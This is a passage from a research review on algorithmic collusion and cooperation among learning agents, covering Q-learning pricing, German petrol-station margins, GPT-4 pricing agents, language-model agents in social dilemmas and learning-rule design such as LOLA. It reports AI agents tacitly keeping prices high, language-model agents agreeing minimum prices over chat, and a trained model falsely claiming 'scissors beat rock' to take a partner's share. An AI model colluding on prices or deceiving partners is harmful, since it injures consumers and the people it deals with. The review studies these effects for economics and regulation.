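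The evidence thus firmly establishes that the learners charge high prices, but it is doubtful that they have learned to defend those prices. A rival's reaction does make the simplest price cut unprofitable, but a more capable competitor could find a plan that beats these learners. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that they are failing to compete.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, with positive probability, Q-learning firms settle permanently on high prices without any punishment.

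### Training time, exploration and identical rivals

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues simulated, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) concludes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in a simulator first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained learners with new partners, without further exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but the learners recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

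Prices do not recover if the learners cannot adapt to their new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched frozen learners from different pairs, average prices dropped from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. Learners from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better when they exchanged partners. Training in a simulator therefore doesn't give a firm a strategy that will keep prices high against every rival, although it could shorten later learning. A firm could also skip the learning and install a rule that matches high prices and punishes price cuts. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* follows such a rule, which Q-learning had found beforehand.

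The re-matching results are also relevant to the objection that researchers put identical algorithms on both sides. The re-matched learners had the same learning rule, settings and market, and differed only in their random histories, yet coordination collapsed. Using the same algorithm is therefore not enough for high prices, though it may make them easier to reach. Calvano and colleagues varied the learning and exploration settings between rivals, but considered competition between different types of algorithm an open question. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises the same objection about newer pricing agents, since real firms use different models, instructions and update schedules.

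The results also depend on exploration and starting values. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, exploration fades to zero, so a pair of learners can settle without ever testing most alternatives again. The profit gain stayed above 70% across the several sets of starting estimates they tried, and it was close to 100% when all the estimates started very high and exploration was switched off. In that case, a learner lowers its estimate for each price it tries, so it moves on to other prices without random exploration. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and his co-authors later classified high prices produced by such optimistic starting values as spurious.

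The number of available prices seems to matter more than the original 2020 study suggested. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that with 100 prices instead of 15, average prices were 24% of the way to the monopoly price. That corresponds to a profit gain of about 37%, well below the 70% in the 2020 study. However, the newer study stopped training after two million periods, while the 2020 study continued until strategies were stable.

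### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot show whether this happens in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, provided the first evidence from a market where many firms had adopted pricing software. They studied German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017.

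The researchers had the prices but did not know which stations used the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, explain their method in a summary that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*:

1. For each station, find the week with the sharpest change in each of four habits: how often it changes its price, how fast it responds to competitors, and how it responds to oil prices and to local weather.
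2. Count the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fall within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.
3. Predict each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that adopted. A well-run station might both adopt software and earn more for other reasons, but its brand's decision should not depend on how well that one station is run.
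4. Use these predictions to estimate how adoption affects the margin between retail and wholesale prices.

Adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Software can also raise profits by predicting demand better, but that should help stations without competitors too. These results are therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition.

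The estimates depend on a guess about which stations adopted pricing algorithms. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) identified adopters by three pricing habits instead of four, and classified about 30% of stations that way. The main result was the same: margins were higher only where both competing stations had adopted. It therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact definition of an adopter.

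The data do not show what learning rule the stations' software used, or whether it was still learning. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that the software, Pricecast Fuel, uses deep neural networks, but this leaves open what it learns from and how it treats competitors. At least three explanations fit the higher margins:

- The programs learned separately that price cuts don't pay.
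- Competing stations used the same supplier, whose software coordinated their prices or was simply designed to keep them high. Harrington (2024) points out that stations across Germany widely adopted the software of one company, a2i Systems.
- The programs reacted so quickly that undercutting became pointless. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay show that fast automated pricing can support high prices without the usual collusive strategies.

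Assad and her co-authors say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software, because the explanations call for different responses.

In both the simulations and the petrol data, prices rose without any known agreement, but only when competing sellers all used algorithms. The increases were roughly similar in size. A price of 1.775 in Calvano and colleagues' market means a margin 64% above the competitive one, compared with an increase of almost 40% at the German stations. This comparison is loose because nobody knows how competitive the stations were before 2017. The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, and interprets the delay as a sign of slow learning.

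But the German programs can't have learned in much the same way as the simulated Q-learners. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes a year, and at that rate 850,000 periods would take over two centuries. If the programs did learn to keep prices high, they either learned far more efficiently than the simulated Q-learners or had learned most of it beforehand.

The stations also reacted to price changes differently from the simulated learners. After both stations in a market adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut with an immediate cut, but their reactions to price rises did not change. The simulated learners cut their prices in response to rises as well as cuts, so the stations' behavior looks more like defending a high price.

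Pricing software can also lower prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that landlords who use the software adjust rents more closely to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also give firms a stronger incentive to undercut a cartel when they expect high demand.

### Language models that set prices

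Large language models avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for the two firms in Calvano and colleagues' market. In each period, an agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or retaliation or reveal that the competitor was a computer program. The model did not change during the experiment, so the agents could adapt only through this history and their notes.

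Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. In the first set they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the second they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level under both sets. Under the first set they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to those of a monopolist. When asked, the agents under the first set said that undercutting brings in more sales, so the difference did not come from missing information.

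The researchers also looked for a reason in the agents' notes. Of about 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers went back to early periods of the recorded runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence like these, such as one advising against drastic price cuts. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between notes and prices that worries about price wars contribute to the effect, but it doesn't show that they explain most of it.

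High prices persisted with random noise, with unequal demand, and when different pricing algorithms competed. Results were similar with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. At ten price changes a day, 300 periods take a month, so the objection about training time is much weaker.

The learning rule these agents use is harder to identify, because most of their knowledge of pricing comes from training on text. Fish and colleagues leave open what part of that training makes the agents avoid price wars. Two firms that use the same model also start with the same training, which makes them less independent than two Q-learners that start from scratch.

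Language models can also divide up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which model-run firms that sold several goods each came to specialise in different goods without communicating. When agents can communicate, some form open cartels. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, although their only instruction was to maximise profit.

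### What competition law covers

Competition law centers on the difference between agreeing on prices and arriving at the same high prices without an agreement. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains that in the United States, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whatever its effect or intent. But firms that reach high prices without communicating generally break no law, and according to *Learning to Charge More*, this includes firms whose algorithms learned to do so on their own. The US cases brought so far have alleged some kind of agreement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon had agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

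Many of the newer cases involve competitors that use the same supplier's pricing software. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The plaintiffs argue that landlords used the software to coordinate. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, quotes a RealPage executive on the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." In June 2026, consumers in California filed a proposed class action against petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, alleging that they used an AI pricing tool to inflate prices illegally (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026). Such cases do not show how courts would treat algorithms that learned separately.

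US officials have begun to hold firms responsible for understanding their software. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues.

Calvano and colleagues note that regulators can demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they can't do with a manager. Clark and Ershov suggest running such tests before firms use the software, and flagging programs that punish price cuts. This check would miss algorithms that keep prices high without punishment. Testing a program against its usual partner could also make it look more collusive than it would be with a new competitor, since learners coordinated badly when re-matched.

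A regulator could ban threats, but the computer scientist Aaron Roth, who studied this option with four colleagues, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out" (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025). The regulator could instead look at prices alone, since these are what harm consumers. It would then have to work out the competitive price, which is easy in a simulated market with a known demand formula and much harder at a petrol station.

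## Evidence from language model agents in social dilemmas

Unlike a Q-learner, an agent built on a large language model has no one-line formula for how its behaviour changes. The model gets most of its information about games and people from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The prompt describes the game, and before each move the agent also receives a record of earlier rounds, which can change what it does next.

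"Every agent follows learning rule L" therefore means little until the researcher says which process is supposed to be L. There are three main candidates:

- Reinforcement learning in the game changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text.
- The weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only to what it reads in its context window, the text it can take in at once.
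- Agents that earn little copy more successful agents, or make way for them, so the population changes from one generation to the next.

Only studies that vary one of these processes answer the question Leibo and colleagues asked in 2017. Many other studies put already trained models into a game and record their moves, which measures only how cooperative those models are under one prompt.

### Reinforcement learning in the game

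Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the closest counterpart to the 2017 experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three repeated two-player dilemmas, with each model playing against itself. Their learning rule was a multi-agent version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular way to train language models. The model plays several games from the same starting conditions. Each move's score is the reward the agent earned from that point on, minus the average for the other games. The update makes moves with positive scores more likely. For example, if the agent earns 10, 14, 12 and 8 from some point on in four games, the other three games average 10 when scoring the second, so its move at that point scores 14 − 10 = 4.

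All the models became greedy in all three games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they at first earned more than mutual defectors do, but lost this advantage during training. Unlike the 2017 agents in Gathering, they could see earlier rounds, so they could have reciprocated. The result agrees with mathematical analysis of selfish gradient learners, which typically end up defecting against each other when they play in fixed pairs.

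The researchers designed one of the games, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other. The players see only their own hands, exchange messages, and then each propose how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the proposals. Two players who always ask for everything get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they instead leave all the coins to whoever values them more, each earns 100 half the time, or 50 on average. After GRPO training, Qwen agents honestly told each other which hands they held but still asked for all the coins, so they earned exactly 27.5.

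When Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for the pair's total earnings instead of its own, the same algorithm produced agents that earned 49.9. This changes the agents' objective but not the learning rule. The agents were also easy to exploit, earning only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

A separate experiment compared two learning rules for Qwen agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One of them, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the update that accounts for the partner's gains and losses. Agents trained with this term earned an average of 2.96 per round, while agents trained without it but otherwise identically earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. Each average comes from three training runs, but the difference is far larger than the spread between runs. This is an answer to the 2017 question for language models, since changing the learning rule in the same game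 changed the outcome from mutual defection to cooperation.

Training can also harm a partner that does not learn. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model's earnings in Trust-and-Split rose while its partner's fell. The Qwen model sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

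The greedy results come from models that played only against copies of themselves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train smaller sequence models against a varied pool of partners, and the models learned to cooperate. The greedy results are therefore not enough to conclude that self-interested training always makes language models defect.

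A cooperative reward during training also does not guarantee cooperation elsewhere. Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in organisations of up to nine agents, all rewarded for the group's result, across 147 kinds of task. They tested it at several points during training in classic collective-action games. Cooperation did not improve uniformly and depended on the incentives and on enforcement. The researchers did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so they cannot tell what the shared reward contributed.

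### Adaptation with fixed weights

When the weights are fixed, the agent's learning rule is how the model responds to the record of past play. Nobody specifies this rule explicitly, but researchers can change how much of the record the agent sees. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play seven dilemmas for 200 rounds, showing them either the last two rounds or the last forty. They tested seven families of open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, using three versions from each family: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned on demonstrations, and one trained further on preferences or rewards.

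A longer history reduced cooperation in every fine-tuned model. Averaged over the six games with two actions, cooperation fell by about 8 percentage points after training on demonstrations and 11 after the further training. In the pretrained models it fell by only about 1 point on average, and it rose in five of the seven families. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had earlier reported that long histories often trap agents in cycles of retaliation. Fine-tuning a model to reason about the future reduced the problem, including in games it was not trained on.

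Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models cooperated less overall. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others, and with forty visible rounds, the pretrained models cooperated in 54% of decisions at the highest benefit. The fine-tuned versions cooperated in 16% and 12%. But the pretrained models' rate stayed between 53% and 54% at every benefit level tested, close to the rate expected from random choice. In this game, fine-tuning may have mainly made the models more responsive to payoffs, rather than more selfish. Random choice explains the results of the other games less easily, since the pretrained models cooperated about 87% of the time in one of them.

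Changing the model also changes its partners, and therefore the history it reads. To separate these effects, the researchers gave different versions of the model identical records of past play. The models' choices depended on whether the instructions described the round as final or described possible future rounds, so these agents do not respond to the record alone.

Other models hardly adapt to the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five commercial models in a collective-risk game with six players. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. If every player contributes an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Players who care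 about average earnings therefore gain from reaching the target only if p is above one half. The table gives average contributions when six copies of a model played together. The columns headed "goal stated" show results for a neutrally worded prompt stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 and 0.9, average | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
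| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even at p = 0, where a contribution loses money and protects nobody. Their groups would look highly cooperative to someone who tested only high risks. Human groups in the original experiment, by contrast, reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

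The models did react to one another. In games with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, and risk explained at most 5%. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models that always cooperated with each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma moved to mutual defection when paired with a small model that defected. In the collective-risk game, groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When a copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually contributes nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

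Punishment has had a smaller role among language models than among people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's fund. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, possibly because a punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, while a reward moves a token from one agent to another.

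The paper concludes that reasoning models are worse at cooperating, but in its results for o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, but varying the effort within one model isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1-mini with Llama, which differ in many other ways.

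Most work on shared resources likewise observes models that have already been trained. It often uses GovSim, a simulation in which agents who can talk to each other manage a fishery, a pasture or pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the original GovSim study found that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of extraction. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the work with newer models and found that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4-turbo. These results compare how well models manage a shared resource, but they do not show whether a different way of adapting would have saved or ruined it.

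### Selection and imitation

A population of language model agents can change even if no model does, because users switch to whatever works. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated this with a donor game. Twelve copies of a model met in changing pairs. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, and a little further back along the chain of earlier encounters. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The simulation ran for ten generations.

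Donations among GPT-4o agents declined in all five runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three runs out of five. The first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so there may be a threshold, although five runs are too few to establish one. When agents could also give up resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's, Claude agents did even better, but Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did much worse because they punished in 14% of encounters. All the models had the same rule of survival and copying, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the rule itself.

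Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated a much larger population of 512 users. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, under either selfish or collective instructions, and then to turn the strategies into code. The users started with a mix of models and instructions and played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more.

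In one of the games, players shared a resource. If everyone shows restraint, the group takes half the stock, which then grows back completely, but a single round in which everyone extracts intensively permanently depletes it. The table shows the average state of the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst total payoff the game allows and 100% at the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective instructions | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective instructions | Groups of 64: welfare |
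| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them consist entirely of cooperative agents, who then earn more than the rest of the population. If half of users give collective instructions, a random group of 4 is entirely collective one time in 16. A random group of 64 is almost never entirely collective, so nearly all groups have the same mixture, and the selfish agents in each group earn more than the cooperative ones.

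But in the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive to contribute. A contribution of 1 is doubled and shared equally, so it returns 0.50 to the contributor in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The collapse in large groups is thus partly due to this weaker incentive. Adjusting the multiplier to keep the contributor's return constant would separate the effect of the incentive from that of group size itself.

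Huynh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the group size at six and varying the population size. When the whole population was one group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than its partners. This follows from the rules, since all members of a group share the same outcome and whoever contributed less has more left. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed between games, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because agents could copy members of groups that had succeeded.

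Both studies vary the conditions under which imitation works, whereas a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, which Huynh and colleagues describe, varied the selection rule itself. The evolving prompts collapsed into defection when individual agents were selected but stayed prosocial when whole groups were selected. Like the comparison of update rules by Piche and colleagues, this experiment is direct evidence of how a rule affects a population.

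Evidence that punishment sustains cooperation when agents imitate each other is weaker. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) placed eight agents in a dilemma about sharing restaurant bills and let them imitate agents who did better. Cooperation spread when punishers were present, as an older mathematical model had predicted. However, the prompts specified each agent's strategy, such as always cooperating and punishing defectors, so the experiment mainly confirms that language models can carry out the older model's strategies.

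### Models that have read about the games

Language models' training text includes textbook discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games. A model that plays Tit-for-Tat may be repeating advice about a famous game, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar dilemma with the same incentives. Vallinder and Hughes add that a game may be common in one model's training text and rare in another's, which would distort comparisons between models.

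The simplest way to keep a model from recognising a game is to disguise it. Piche and colleagues never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma to their agents and called the two actions A and B. A model could still recognise the game from its payoffs, so the new game, Trust-and-Split, is a better safeguard. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) went further and withheld the payoff rules, so agents had to infer the consequences of their actions from experience.

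When Huynh and colleagues replaced phrases such as "climate account" and removed the name of the dilemma, most models still contributed at zero risk. But the neutral version kept the numbers from the original human experiment, which a model might also recognise. A more informative test was to ask the models separately which plan would earn more. Three of them mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk but contributed almost the same amount in both cases, so a model can evidently identify the better plan without following it.

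Pretraining data is less of a problem when comparing learning rules. If two copies of Qwen start from the same weights and only the update rule differs, both were pretrained on the same text, so that text alone cannot explain why only one ends up defecting. Pretraining may still limit how far the result extends to agents that start with random moves, as in Gathering.

### Prompts and model versions

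Small changes in wording can affect agents' behavior more than most experimental treatments do. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents cooperated 98% of the time when their persona was written in a plain format, but 23% of the time when what the researchers considered the same persona was written in a descriptive format. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

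Changing the format had a larger effect on three of the four models when they played copies of themselves than when they played opponents with fixed strategies. GPT-5.2's cooperation shifted by an average of 27 points against fixed strategies, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. The fourth model, DeepSeek, was slightly less sensitive when playing a copy. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a group of agents will be as stable as a single agent tested with the same prompt.

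Several studies test whether their results depend on the wording of the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story for two of their models and found similar patterns. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each instruction, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective one. In the collective-risk game, two rewordings barely changed the average contributions of four models, but one of the rewordings lowered Grok 4.20's average from 35 units to 21. Deleting two hints about an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's average from 18 to 35. Findings that hold under such changes deserve more trust, though a few rewordings cover very little of what a user might write.

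Model versions change too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that cooperation differs across providers and generations. If a company updates or withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Researchers who use open weights avoid this problem and can test whether a result holds in more than one model family. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy when trained with ordinary GRPO, but the cooperative results with the modified rule come only from Qwen. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, an open model from another family, all three training runs broke down and the model's output became malformed.

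## Evidence from attempts to design better learning rules

Advantage Alignment, the update rule that made Piche and colleagues' Qwen agents cooperate, is one of a series of attempts to design better learning rules for social dilemmas. These attempts address prescriptive questions, but they also produce descriptive evidence, because designers have to run a new rule against others to find out what it does.

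What counts as a better learning rule depends on whether the designer controls one agent, all of them or only the conditions under which they interact. Someone advising a single firm has to take the rivals' programs as they are. Someone designing a whole team can remove the conflict between individual and group interests by having every agent maximise the team's reward, although the agents still have to learn to coordinate. A regulator can change what agents earn or are allowed to do, but the result depends on how the agents respond.

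### Criteria for a good rule

The best-known formal criterion for a single agent's rule is "no regret", also called universal consistency. An agent's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always taking that action against the moves its opponents actually made. A rule meets the criterion if, in the long run, the agent's average regret per round falls to zero or below for every action.

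In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent would have earned 1 more by defecting in each round in which it cooperated. The agent's average regret is therefore the share of rounds in which it cooperated, so a no-regret learner has to stop cooperating. Two Tit-for-Tat players who earn 3 each have a regret of 1 per round, while two permanent defectors who earn 1 each have none. The no-regret criterion is misleading here because it holds the opponent's moves fixed, although a Tit-for-Tat player would have answered defection with defection.

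Young's *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* describes where such learners end up in general. If all players use a simple no-regret rule called regret matching, their average play approaches the set of "coarse correlated equilibria". These are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action while the others kept to the pattern. In this dilemma, a player who commits to defecting gains 1 for every round in which the pattern has it cooperate, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

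In 2001, Bowling and Veloso proposed that a learner should always converge to a stationary policy, and that it should converge to a best response if its opponent converges to a stationary policy. Shoham and colleagues considered these conditions too weak because many opponents never become stationary, and too strong because no learner can find an exact best response to every possible strategy. The conditions also favour the wrong rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-Tat fails them because it earns 3 per round against an unconditional cooperator, when defecting would earn 4. Always defecting passes if "stationary" means playing with fixed probabilities regardless of what has happened before.

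Powers and Shoham set three requirements in 2005, which depend on a chosen class of target opponents:

- Targeted optimality: the learner earns close to the best possible payoff against any target opponent.
- Safety: against anyone else, it earns at least close to what it could guarantee itself.
- Auto-compatibility: it performs well against copies of itself.

The last requirement helps in social dilemmas, because a rule that always defects does badly against a copy of itself. Powers and Shoham gave an algorithm that provably meets all three requirements when the targets are stationary opponents, and they later extended the approach to opponents who react to recent play. But an opponent who is still learning may be neither a target nor a copy, and then the learner only has to be safe. In this dilemma, that means earning about 1 per round, even if it could have earned 3 by teaching the opponent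 to cooperate.

Theorems limit what any criterion can reasonably demand. Young and Dean Foster proved in 2001 that perfectly rational players who are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs may never learn to predict each other. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if players know only their own payoffs and respond only to a fixed number of recent rounds, no rule makes their play converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules that include some random search can avoid this limitation. Young points out that requiring only payoffs that match some equilibrium of the repeated game is too weak a criterion, because folk theorems allow nearly any payoffs.

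### A reciprocating agent for complex games

Tit-for-Tat needs a partner whose moves are labelled "cooperate" and "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version for Markov games, where no such labels exist. It works as follows:

1. Before meeting its partner, the agent trains two pairs of policies in simulation. One pair maximises the two players' total reward, and in the other each player maximises its own. These serve as the cooperative and the defecting policies.
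2. In the real game, the agent starts with its cooperative policy. After each move by the partner, it simulates how the game would continue from that move and from the move that the cooperative policy recommends. The difference in the partner's expected reward is the partner's "debit".
3. When the accumulated debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to its defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained.
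4. The agent then returns to cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a single defection gives a debit of 1, and each round of punishment costs the partner 2. With γ at 0.9, one round of punishment is enough, because the partner loses 1.8 in present value. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a fully informed partner does best by cooperating if, in every state, the gap between the values of mutual cooperation and mutual defection exceeds the largest one-step gain divided by γ. They also assume that defecting is the best reply during punishment. In this game the condition is 2/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, or γ > 1/3, the same threshold as for players who never forgive a defection.

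They tested the agent in Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two selfishly trained agents take every coin. The table shows the average total reward of the strategy in each row, over 1,000 games per pairing.

| Strategy | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner reciprocates |
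| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defects | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Reciprocates | 69 | −14 | 63 |

The reciprocator doesn't have the highest score in any column. It has an advantage only if the partner adapts. A partner that picks the best of these three strategies will defect against a cooperator or a defector, leaving the cooperator with −56 and the defector with 2. It will cooperate with a reciprocator, which then gets 69.

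Lerer and Peysakhovich checked whether a real learner adapts in this way by training a new selfish agent against each fixed strategy. The agent learned to exploit the cooperator and to grab all coins against the defector, but to cooperate with the reciprocator. They could not repeat this test in their other game, a modified Pong, because training was unstable.

Measuring defection by how much the partner gained from it was important. A comparison agent that switched to permanent defection after any unexpected move earned only 2 when paired with its own copy, compared with 63 for the reciprocator, because it treated harmless differences in movement as defection. But the design requires the agent to know the partner's rewards and have a simulator of the game, and both agents must share a definition of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as achieving the highest total reward, which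 is reasonable in symmetric games but may not be in others.

They also state that two Tit-for-Tat players are not in equilibrium, since the best reply to Tit-for-Tat is to always cooperate. This claim is too strong for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without errors. Unconditional cooperation earns 3 per round against Tit-for-Tat, the same as Tit-for-Tat itself, so neither player gains by switching to it, and mutual Tit-for-Tat is a Nash equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3. They are right when players can make errors, because Tit-for-Tat responds to an accidental defection with another defection.

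### Learning that anticipates learning

Lerer and Peysakhovich programmed reciprocity into their agent. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, instead changed the learning rule and found that reciprocity emerged. Their rule, known as LOLA, starts from ordinary gradient ascent. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected discounted rewards. A naive learner updates

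θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and δ is the step size. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take such a step itself, of size η, and maximises its own reward after that step. To a first approximation, this adds a term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

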